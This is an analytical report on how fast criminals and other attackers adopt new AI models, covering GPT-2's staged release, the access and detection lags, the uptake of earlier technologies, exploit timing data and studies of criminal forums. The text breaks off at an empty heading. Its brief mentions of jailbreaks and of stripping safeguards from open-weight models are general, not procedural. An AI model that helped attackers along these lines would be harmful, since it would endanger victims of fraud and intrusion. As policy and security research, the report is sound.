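# How quickly malicious actors exploit newly released AI models

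## What staged release assumes about attackers

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available in steps, by size, user group or date. Developers adopt it mostly because they worry about misuse. They expect criminals, propagandists and hostile states to exploit a capable new model soon after they get access to it, and they hope a delay will give everyone else time to prepare. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until that November.

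### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on about eight million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and wrote remarkably coherent paragraphs for its time. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of real people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords and other sensitive information). OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding it would at least limit how many organisations did so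 at first.

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for the larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it began calling its approach staged release, which MIT Technology Review reported as a revision of its earlier stance. The four versions came out as follows.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
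| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse, and a template contract for sharing models with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code for a detector of GPT-2's output |

OpenAI spent part of the nine months looking for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divided potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, some of them merely curious. The middle tier was programmers able to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state. OpenAI's team then monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history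 of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence.

Solaiman and colleagues found that forum users discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants showed a poor grasp of machine learning. The team attributed the interest to press coverage. By November some people had suggested using the model for spam and phishing, but the team saw nobody writing code or documentation for it. One practical obstacle was that GPT-2 could not consistently produce convincing messages without a person checking them.

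This silence is reasonable evidence about amateurs who talk in public, but almost none about professionals who don't. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the two lower tiers are easier to observe, that state-level groups are notoriously hard to monitor, and that such groups might be working on language models unseen. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. This gap matters less than it might seem for judging the delay, because the team expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers.

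OpenAI returned to the question in 2020, when it described GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 with 175 billion parameters. Its staff had continued to monitor forums and chat groups where people discuss disinformation, malware and computer fraud. They reported much discussion of misuse after GPT-2's release in spring 2019, but fewer cases of experimentation and no successful deployments since then. The discussion correlated with media coverage of language models. To assess the top tier of attackers, OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no discernible change in operations that might have benefited from language models. They attributed this to a lack of convincing evidence that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and to immature methods for steering the output. A propaganda bot that wrote coherently 99% of the time would still need a person to catch its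 errors.

These findings concern the models of 2019 and 2020 and do not carry over to today's far more capable models. In 2024, Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that every misuse on the February list had happened, though mostly much later, with much better systems, and with less effect than he and his colleagues had feared. He attributed part of the error to imagining attackers as an evil OpenAI with the same skills and resources. Few such groups exist, and misuse spread only once simple interfaces let ordinary people operate the models. OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution".

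### Weights, access and safeguards

What a developer can delay, and for how long, depends on how it releases a model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its weights, the parameters that hold everything it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible. Hosting sites can take copies down, which hinders casual users, but a determined user will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

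The alternative is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers and let people send requests to the model. If only vetted users can do so, this is called restricted access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that under such an arrangement the operator can still monitor use, slow it down, cut off a user, and repair or retire the model. A developer that releases the weights loses all of these controls, and other people soon circulate altered versions that the developer never tested.

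Most developers also build in safeguards, meaning training, filters and account monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Someone attacking a hosted model has to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and the developer may notice and block it. Someone with a downloaded copy has an easier task because further training can remove the safeguards altogether. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this. The concern is the minority who are motivated to try.

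OpenAI released the full GPT-2 with open weights in November 2019, but it released GPT-3 in June 2020 as a hosted service for a small group of users. Hosting let the company observe misuse that nobody could have documented by reading forums. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

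Restricted access has since gained a more specific purpose, which is to favor those who defend computer networks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes ways for developers to give these defenders earlier or better access than everyone else, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking.

### Five lags

There is no single answer to how quickly malicious actors exploit a new model, because people measure between different events. Five intervals need separating. The access lag runs from a model's announcement until offenders can use it or an equivalent. The trial lag runs from access until observers first see offenders experimenting, and the operational lag runs from access until offenders use the model in real offences against victims. The spread lag runs from the first operational use until such use is common among offenders of that kind. The detection lag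 runs from a misuse until outsiders learn of it.

| Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, year one | A developer announces a model | |
| 1 June, year one | Offenders can use it or an equivalent | Access lag: 3 months |
| 15 June, year one | Offenders post their first experiments | Trial lag: 2 weeks |
| 1 December, year one | An offender uses it against a real victim | Operational lag: 6 months |
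| 1 March, year two | A security company reports that offence | Detection lag: 3 months |
| 1 December, year two | The use is common among such offenders | Spread lag: 12 months |

A newspaper reader would date the first crime to a year after the announcement, although the offender needed only six months with the model. Someone reading the forums in June might conclude that misuse had begun within two weeks. Of the lags in the table, withholding a model directly lengthens only the access lag. The trial, operational and spread lags depend on the offenders and how useful they find the model, and the detection lag depends on who is monitoring for misuse.

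The scheme gives rather patchy results for GPT-2. The access lag was zero for the smallest version. For the full version it was between six and nine months, since OpenAI knew of no public model of that size in August but acknowledged by November that others had released larger ones. The operational lag has no end date. Monitoring up to 2020 suggests that it exceeded a year in the lower tiers, and outsiders cannot tell how long it was in the top tier. A long detection lag may also hide earlier misuse. In March 2022, OpenAI described the people it had caught misusing GPT-3, so the public may have waited up to 21 months to learn of the earliest cases.

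### Four assumptions

The argument for withholding a model rests on four assumptions about the world, and it needs all of them. Each is open to test.

Staged release assumes that offenders adopt new models fast. If they take years, little misuse would have happened anyway in the few months a developer can hold a model back. A long delay before offenders put a model to use would count against this assumption, provided they could freely obtain the model and it was good enough to help them. GPT-2 was free to download from late 2019, and ordinary criminals apparently didn't use it, but it was a poor tool, so we can't tell whether they were slow to adopt it or had good reason to ignore it. It would also count against fast adoption if forum talk about better models again rose with press coverage and produced no working tools.

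The next assumption is that lack of skill holds back many would-be offenders and that the model would supply that skill. Withholding a model makes most sense if both parts are true, but either can be false. People may instead be held back by lack of money or accomplices, or by fear of arrest, and some can already pay a specialist to do the skilled part of a crime. The model may also take skill to use, as GPT-2 did for the forum users who discussed it in 2019. Evidence against the assumption would include trials in which novices with a model do no better than novices with an ordinary search engine, or a run of real cases in which the people using AI were experienced offenders who were only working faster.

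A delay also requires that the restriction holds and that no other model or tool gives offenders roughly what the withheld one would have. Restrictions can fail abruptly. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) somebody leaked them 12 days later. Substitutes take longer to appear but are harder to prevent. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich who had replicated it decided not to publish, while a group at Brown University released its copy partly to show that it could be done. Clark suspects that withholding the model provoked some of these efforts.

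Training costs also fall quickly. Clark put the price of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later. Helen Toner argues more generally in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the most advanced models may stay expensive, but any fixed level of capability, including a dangerous one, rapidly becomes cheaper and more widely available. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* likewise concludes that measures which raise the cost of acquisition gain only limited time.

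That window need not be the same for everyone. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) gives attackers and defenders separate waiting times for a substitute and points out that withholding delays only those who lack another route. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years, so the restriction would leave the attackers four to five months ahead. These figures are illustrative, not measured. They also don't show that release would be better, since casual offenders may have no substitute at all and would gain the most from it. A leaked copy, a dependable jailbreak or a comparable model in offenders' hands before the delay ends would count against the third assumption in a given case.

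Finally, defenders must use the time they gain. Toner, in an interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, called the interval between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer", and a buffer in which nobody adapts only moves the harm to a later date. Commey states the requirement for a release that favours defenders as

T_P < min{T_S, τ},

where T_P is the time at which the chosen defenders finish putting their protection in place, T_S the time at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the date of public release. Receiving the model early does not satisfy the condition. Only finished protection does.

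An attacker has to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe the defender's longer process, which involves finding the flaw, writing, testing and shipping a repair, and waiting for users to install it. The repair can even help the attacker, who may compare the old and new software to locate the flaw. In their game-theoretic model, the attacker keeps the time advantage if both sides get the same AI at once, whereas giving it to defenders first provides a useful head start. They took their estimates of what each side could do from a panel of language models, so the result shows how staged release could help but does not measure any actual head start.

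This last assumption would be undermined if the flaws were still unfixed when the delay ended, or if the defences made no difference to victims. GPT-2 is a small example. In August 2019 OpenAI judged that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work. The detector it released with the full model in November was about 95% accurate, which the company said was too low for use on its own.

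## How offenders took up earlier technologies

Offenders' record with earlier technologies allows a first test of the assumption that they adopt new ones fast. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, note that criminologists have mostly asked how people become delinquent and why they stop, and have rarely asked how new criminal techniques appear and spread. Much of the theory therefore comes from outside criminology, and the best measurements come from computer security.

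### How a new practice spreads

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard account of how innovations spread in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. He defined diffusion as the spread of a new practice through a social group over time, as members tell one another about it. In his account, each person who encounters the innovation goes through five stages.

1. Knowledge: the person learns that the innovation exists and how it works.
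2. Persuasion: the person forms a good or bad opinion of it, often by talking to peers.
3. Decision: the person adopts or rejects it, usually after trying it out.
4. Implementation: the person puts it to use.
5. Confirmation: the person keeps it, adapts it to other needs or gives it up.

A newspaper story can take thousands of offenders through the knowledge stage in a day. Most of the forum users who discussed GPT-2 in 2019 got no further than forming an opinion of it. The trial lag ends when offenders start testing a model before deciding whether to adopt it, and the operational lag ends at implementation. Offenders can still drop the model at the confirmation stage, so a burst of early experiments is weak evidence of lasting use.

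Rogers also listed five attributes that affect how fast people adopt something: its advantage over what they already have, its compatibility with their needs and values, its complexity, how easily they can try it, and how easily they can see it work for others. A chatbot is simple to use because it takes ordinary language, and anyone can try it within minutes. Its advantage is less obvious to a fraudster who already has phishing messages that work. Compatibility depends on how the model is released, since a careful offender will dislike the monitoring of a hosted model and may prefer an open-weight one. Offenders will also find it hard to see a model work for others, because someone who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Rogers's theory therefore predicts that trials of a new model will be quick and widespread, but that adoption will be much slower and patchier.

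Rogers sorted the members of a group by when they adopt an innovation. Innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority 34%, the late majority another 34%, and laggards the last 16%. The running total of adopters follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Rogers derived these percentages by assuming that adoption times follow a bell curve and dividing it at fixed distances from the average, not by measuring a real population. Dupont and colleagues treat them as indicative only.

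The groups are still useful for interpreting evidence about offenders. Among 10,000 fraudsters who will eventually use some tool, 250 are innovators, and an observer who sees them at work may wrongly conclude that the other 9,750 will soon follow. The next 1,350 are early adopters, who are respected by their peers and choosier than the innovators about what they endorse. If they find a model useless, it may never reach the majority. Rogers acknowledged that research in his field was biased towards innovations that succeeded, and the S-curve describes only those.

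Few criminologists have used diffusion theory. Dupont and colleagues cite Koller's work on subprime lending fraud and Panas and Ninni's work on illegal music downloads among students, where personal contacts had influenced 80% of adopters. Dupont and colleagues suspect that criminologists neglected the theory because they wrongly assumed that criminals lack the openness to new ideas that adoption requires.

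Social learning theory is the nearest equivalent within criminology. Edwin Sutherland argued in the 1940s that people learn crime from those they associate with, and Ronald Akers later extended the idea. In this theory, a person spends time with offenders, picks up attitudes that excuse the offence, copies what they do, and continues if the rewards outweigh the punishments. A powerful model would therefore give an isolated novice technique without the attitudes, contacts and encouragement that normally come with it. Misuse should then spread among acquaintances, starting wherever someone trusted shows that the model works, and the release date should matter little. But a model can also explain, correct and encourage, so it might replace part of what a mentor does.

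Dupont and colleagues consider social learning theory adequate for fairly stable offences such as street crime, but less suited to cybercrime, where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

### The arms race with preventers

Paul Ekblom, a criminologist who spent much of his career at the British Home Office, centred his work on how offenders and the people who try to stop them adapt to each other, which he compared to species evolving against each other. An offender finds an opportunity, preventers close it, and the offender looks for a way round, which they must then close too. For example, when burglars blew safe locks open with gunpowder, manufacturers redesigned the locks, and burglars moved on to nitroglycerine and later to cutting torches. The Swiss criminologist Martin Killias described crime waves in a similar way. A social or technical change opens a breach, many offenders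 exploit it, and crime falls again once laws or precautions have closed it.

Applied to a new AI model, Ekblom's account predicts that any particular misuse will rise and then decline as preventers respond, and that offenders will adapt to the safeguards too. The outcome depends on which side adapts faster. Preventers are at a disadvantage when they have to repair products that millions of people already own, so Ekblom urged designers to think about misuse before a product goes on sale. A staged release gives designers time to do that. But the theory provides no way to estimate how much time they need, and it does little to predict which technologies offenders will take up.

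### Six steps to a volume crime

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) set out to fill that gap. They treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divide the growth of a new crime into six steps. Ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, illustrates each step.

| Step | In ransomware | What a new AI model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Organisations depend on files held on networked computers | Organisations that adopt AI systems create new targets |
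| Entry barriers | The offender needs working malware and a way into the network | A model could write code and explain techniques |
| Routes to scale | Developers lend the malware to partners for a share of each ransom | A model could write, translate and answer messages to many victims |
| Bottlenecks | The gang must collect and launder the money | Little, if the gang still needs accounts and people to move money |
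| Defenders | Police struggle to reach gangs in other countries | Defenders can use a model as well |
| Saturation | Gangs compete for the same victims | Cheaper attacks could exhaust the supply of easy victims sooner |

The scheme predicts that a new model will speed up a crime only if it eases the step that limits that crime. The history of ransomware fits this well. In 1989 the biologist Joseph Popp mailed out about 20,000 floppy disks carrying a program that hid and scrambled file names, and he asked victims to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. His encryption was easy to undo, but in 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung published a design that removed this weakness. Some gangs tried ransomware in the following decade, but it became a mass crime only after 2013, when gangs began to take payment in Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send across borders without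 a bank. A better program for writing malicious code would have done little for extortionists in 2000, because they had no good way to collect the money.

Lack of capital slows adoption further. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, the *Silicon den* researchers point out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital and has to fund new products from its profits, which they compare to running a start-up on "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) adds that nobody protects a promising criminal idea from predatory rivals, that information spreads poorly, and that both the police and well-paid legitimate jobs take away skilled people. As a result, many experiments fail, and those that succeed take a long time to mature.

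Collier and Clayton (2022) argue in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that new kinds of attack rarely originate in the criminal underground. University researchers, security companies and government agencies invent most of them, while criminals are better at finding uses for mature technology and building a business around it. This suggests that the underground will take up AI models some time after legitimate firms have worked out what the models are good for. Published descriptions of attacks can easily give a different impression because, as Collier and Clayton observe, people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones.

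AI models might not follow this slow pattern. Criminals needed years to adapt earlier technologies before they could make money from them, but a general-purpose chatbot is a finished product. A fraudster can use it to write a fluent letter in Portuguese without further development. A gang that wants a dependable automated hacking tool faces more of the old difficulties. The six steps would therefore imply short lags for misuse that works with an unmodified product and long ones for misuse that needs specialist adaptation.

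### Distrust, specialists and service markets

How offenders organise themselves also affects how quickly they adopt a technology. They cannot sue a supplier who cheats them, and the supplier may be an undercover police officer. The more exclusive cybercrime forums therefore admit people only by invitation or after strict vetting. This distrust keeps effective methods within small groups, which slows their spread and lengthens the detection lag.

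Cybercriminals cooperate on a large scale. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and protectors who trade in marketplaces and form groups that resemble firms. Two such groups were DarkSide, which attacked the fuel company Colonial Pipeline with ransomware in 2021, and REvil, which attacked the software company Kaseya the same year. Because members specialise, one can take up a new tool without the others having to understand it.

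Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and pass the access to a second group, which steals data or installs ransomware. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, the median time from break-in to hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this division of labour appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The figures come from cases serious enough for a victim to hire Mandiant, and they measure how quickly established partners hand over access, not how long the partnerships took to form.

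A criminal group that works faster usually exposes itself more. In *The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks* (2007), Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit compared the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a drug-importing ring in Montreal. The drug ring needed regular income, so its members communicated often and through a busy core. The hijackers had a single distant goal and could rely on sparse, indirect contacts that were harder to trace. This suggests that profit-driven gangs will use a convenient hosted AI model early and accept the risk that its developer notices, while groups preparing one major attack would more likely wait for a model they can run privately. However, two networks are weak evidence for a general rule, and the study compared how they communicated, not how they adopted tools.

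Cybercrime-as-a-service, the market in which specialists rent or sell parts of an offence to less skilled customers, probably speeds up offenders' uptake of new technology more than any other factor. Hughes and colleagues trace its growth from the 1980s and early 1990s, when small numbers of fairly skilled people built their own tools. Larger communities followed, in which beginners used other people's tools, often without understanding them. The tools were hard to operate, so a trade in customer support developed, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the results.

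Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, eventually became a service. Customers pay a website known as a booter or stresser to carry out the attack, and need only name the target. *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers* (2024) examined 42 of these services. Offenders spreading malware could also rent an exploit kit, a package that tests each visitor's browser for known flaws and uses whichever one works. The developers of a kit called Blackhole began renting it out in 2010, and by 2012 it was among the most widely used. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a similar division of labor in ransomware, where brokers sell access to victims' networks and other specialists develop the malware.

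When attacks are sold as a service, many more offenders can benefit from a technology than understand it. If ten booter operators learn to use a new AI model, thousands of customers get better attacks without using the model themselves. The spread lag can then be very short, even when the operational lag was long. *Crime is boring* describes an industry that outsources the tedious work of maintaining such services to poorly paid contractors. A model that took over some of this work might help the operators more than one that invented new attacks.

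### Six technologies and their lags

The table gives approximate dates for six cases. "Common" means common among offenders who commit that type of crime, which is a matter of judgement. Earlier uses may have gone unnoticed.

| Technology | Available | Early documented criminal use | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin in online drug sales | January 2009 | February 2011: the Silk Road market opens (2 years) | 2012 (about 1 year later) |
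| Bitcoin in ransomware | January 2009 | September 2013: CryptoLocker (4 years 8 months) | About 2016 (2 to 3 years later) |
| Published code of the Mirai botnet | 30 September 2016 | 21 October 2016: attack on Dyn (3 weeks) | Late November 2016 (about 5 weeks later) |
| EncroChat encrypted phones | 2016 | 2017 at the latest (about 1 year) | 2020 (about 3 years later) |
| 3D-printed guns | May 2013 | October 2019: attack in Halle, Germany (6 years 5 months) | Not reached in most countries |
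| Rowhammer | June 2014 | No widespread use | Not reached |

Ransomware operators took more than twice as long to adopt Bitcoin as online drug dealers did. Dealers who wanted to sell by post to strangers immediately needed a payment method that bypassed banks. Once Silk Road had shown that they could use Bitcoin for this, sales grew quickly. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2013) monitored the market and estimated its sales at about $1.2 million a month in the first half of 2012. Extortionists, by contrast, needed victims who could obtain bitcoin, and in 2010 hardly any ordinary person or company could.

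Mirai is the fastest case and the closest parallel to an open-weight release. The program takes over home cameras and routers that have factory-set passwords and uses them together to attack one target. Its creators had used it for some weeks before one of them posted the code on a hacking forum. Three weeks later, other people used a variant to attack Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and briefly made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for many users. A team led by Manos Antonakakis counted about 600,000 infected devices at the peak in November and found 33 separate groups of control servers. The code was free and complete, and there was already a market for such attacks.

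EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging. French police were already finding the phones in investigations of organised crime by 2017, and the service had roughly 60,000 users when police shut it down in 2020. Adoption looks fast when measured from the release of this finished product, but free encryption software had been available since 1991, and few offenders had the patience to use it. The lag for an AI model will also depend on whether one counts from the release of the raw model or from when somebody turns it into a tool that ordinary offenders can use.

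The first 3D-printed gun, the Liberator, was a single-shot plastic pistol of doubtful reliability. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times within days, and the press was alarmed, but no wave of crime followed. Where conventional guns are easy to get, offenders had little reason to print a worse one. Six years later, the Halle attacker carried several home-made guns, some with printed parts. Designs have improved greatly since 2020, and police find printed guns more often. As with GPT-2, observers could learn little from the first version about how offenders would respond to later ones.

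Offenders largely ignored Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change value. Researchers demonstrated it in 2014, and Google engineers used it in 2015 to take control of a computer. Hughes and colleagues cite it as a highly complex attack that barely features in real cybercrime, because simpler methods already work. A list of famous cases would omit it and so make offenders look keener on new technology than they are. For the same reason, an average lag calculated from the table would be unreliable. Offenders took up one technology within three weeks and never took up others. How quickly they did so seems to depend on whether the technology arrived ready to use and whether it solved a problem they already had.

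### From disclosure to exploitation

Attackers have exploited disclosed software vulnerabilities often enough that the lag between disclosure and exploitation can be studied statistically. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that does so. Public disclosure gives every attacker the information at once, so the access lag is zero and the delay that follows is almost entirely operational lag. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a patch (a repair), and n-days are those for which a patch already exists.

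Mandiant and its parent company publish an average "time-to-exploit", the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives averages of 63 days for 2018–19 and 32 days for 2021–22. The average fell to 5 days in 2023, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out.

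The average mixes zero-days with n-days, so it does not prove that attackers now need no time at all. If attackers exploit five flaws 20 days before the patch and five others 30 days after it, the average is +5 days. With seven zero-days and three n-days at the same intervals, the average drops to −5 days, although nobody has become faster at exploiting a patched flaw.

The mix of zero-days and n-days also matters in the real series. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities that Mandiant analysed for 2023, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers usually exploited the n-days within a month of the patch, and Mandiant believes they were getting faster. CPO Magazine reports that only two n-days went unexploited for more than six months. It also notes that many first-exploitation dates are estimates,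 because victims often disclose only the month or quarter, or no date at all.

A minority of very late attacks may distort the average in the other direction by pulling it up. FireEye Mandiant, as the company was then called, found that most exploitation in 2018 and 2019 came before the patch or within a few days of it, yet the average for those years was 63 days. Typical attackers may therefore have sped up much less than the fall from 63 days to −7 suggests.

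Other organisations get very different answers by choosing different cases and clocks.

| Source | Cases | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Exploited flaws known to the company | Patch to first attack | Mean −7 days |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | 43 newly exploited, severe flaws | Disclosure to exploitation | Mean 3 days, 71% within a week |
| Steelwise, August 2026 | 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue | Publication to listing as exploited | Median 272 days, 23% within a week |

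The Rapid7 figures come from *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the last row comes from *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026), an analysis for the small consultancy Steelwise. Heaton found that 46.9% of the catalogued flaws took more than a year to be listed. This overstates the delay before exploitation, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA opened the catalogue only in November 2021 and filled it at first with old flaws. A vulnerability from 2017 counts as at least four years late even if criminals used it within a week. Heaton's measure therefore includes the detection lag. Rapid7's sample understates the delay, since 43 severe and newly exploited flaws are hardly typical.

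All three rows leave out the vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the results of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. A statement such as "attackers need three days" therefore applies only to the small, unusual group of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. For a randomly chosen vulnerability, the best forecast is that nobody will exploit it this year.

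The 0.23% figure understates the share of flaws that are ever exploited, because flaws disclosed in August had only weeks to be attacked before the data ended, and some attacks go undetected. Even several times that figure would still be a small fraction.

Publicity is a poor predictor of which flaws attackers choose. Among 2023 vulnerabilities, 72% of those with a published exploit and 58% of those with media coverage had no known attacks. Mandiant found that the difficulty of the exploit and the value of the target mattered more. Attackers quickly took up a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, because it was simple to exploit and they could automate the attack. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network equipment, which drew immediate attention and public exploit code, because they had to defeat several layers of memory protection on each device.

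### The attacker who avoids work

Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams turned this into a formal theory in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (2022). Security managers often assume that attackers will exploit every flaw they can. Allodi and his colleagues instead assume that developing a new exploit has a large one-off cost, and that an attacker who already has a working exploit will put off paying it. A much simplified version of their condition is

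r × ΔN > C,

where r is the profit from each compromised computer, ΔN the number of additional computers that the new exploit would reach, and C the cost of developing it.

Suppose that an attacker earns 50 cents from each compromised computer and that a new exploit costs $40,000 to develop. It would work on 500,000 computers, but the attacker's existing tools already reach 450,000 of those. The new exploit would add only 50,000 computers, worth $25,000, so the attacker waits. As owners patch the old flaws, the number that the existing tools reach falls to 400,000. The new exploit would now add 100,000 computers, worth $50,000, so the attacker develops it, despite being no more skilled than before.

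The model predicts that mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, will tend to use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to add new ones. Allodi and his colleagues tested these predictions on the security company Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million computers, and the records supported all three.

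The more recent figures fit the preference for easy targets. Of the 43 exploited flaws in Rapid7's sample, 34 required neither a login nor any action by the victim. The quick attacks in the same sample are harder to reconcile with slow adoption, but they do not refute it. An attacker who wants to break into one particular bank or ministry gains nothing from an old exploit that works only on other people's computers, so ΔN matters little to that attacker and speed can be very valuable. Mandiant's cases include many such attackers, among them espionage groups that break into network equipment. The theory is also consistent with mass attackers moving fast when a flaw takes little effort to exploit and few owners have patched it.

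An AI model that can write exploits would lower C. In the example above, halving the cost to $20,000 makes the new exploit profitable immediately, at 50,000 extra computers. Google's data for 2026 may show the start of this. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, n-days rose from roughly 2.6 a month to 6.6, so flaws that had already been patched account for more than half of the growth. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to analyse patches and public exploit code, which would let them exploit known flaws sooner. In one case, six groups of attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within seven days of its disclosure. Defenders had found that flaw with an AI agent.

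The evidence that AI caused the increase is still indirect. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers more flaws to choose from whether or not they used AI. The average time to exploit had also halved by 2021–22, largely before the public had access to capable chatbots. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked, though people still chose the targets. That share probably misses some cases, since investigators cannot always tell how an attacker wrote the code.

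If the main effect of new models turns out to be cheaper exploits, the average time-to-exploit will be a poor measure of it. Attackers already exploit the most attractive flaws before or soon after the patch, so that time cannot fall much further. The larger change would be in the flaws they now ignore because exploiting them is unprofitable. The share of vulnerabilities exploited would rise, and the average time-to-exploit could even rise too, because some of the newly exploited flaws would be old.

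## What criminal forums show about speed and skill

Criminal forums let researchers watch offenders try out a new AI model. Members post their first experiments, complain about failures and advertise what they have to sell. Because these posts are dated, they measure the trial lag fairly well. They are a poorer guide to the operational lag, since few people announce a crime in public.

Three studies from 2026 use such records. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts, for AI-related words. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025, and later extended the search to 10 July 2026. Dupont and colleagues obtained threads from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counted AI terms on Dread, a Reddit-like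 discussion site on the anonymity network Tor.

| Study | Material | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads, 3,203 of them read closely | November 2022 to December 2025, then to July 2026 | Forums that anyone can join |
| Dupont and colleagues | 163 threads, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 people | January to July 2025 | 21 forums, from beginners' sites to invitation-only ones |
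| Sundriyal and colleagues | 373,024 posts and comments by 50,761 accounts | February 2018 to January 2026 | Nine fraud-related communities on Dread |

For their close reading, Hughes and colleagues took 300 threads at random, 300 spread across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had identified as discussions of coding with AI. The last group alone would have been misleading because it missed uses in spam and fraud, which were far more common. The language model also labelled 106 threads as cases in which AI had helped somebody past an obstacle. That count is not a reliable estimate of how many people gained from AI, because the researchers found the detailed labels wrong in almost every case. They did not use the labels and based their conclusions about skill on two people's reading of the threads.

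Dupont and colleagues started with 12,707 threads from Flare's search tool and kept 163. They dropped threads about sexual images and automated cryptocurrency trading, and those that only listed tools. Nearly half of the remaining threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, two forums that vet their members, so this study gives a better view of skilled members of the underground than the Cambridge study does.

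### Little help for beginners

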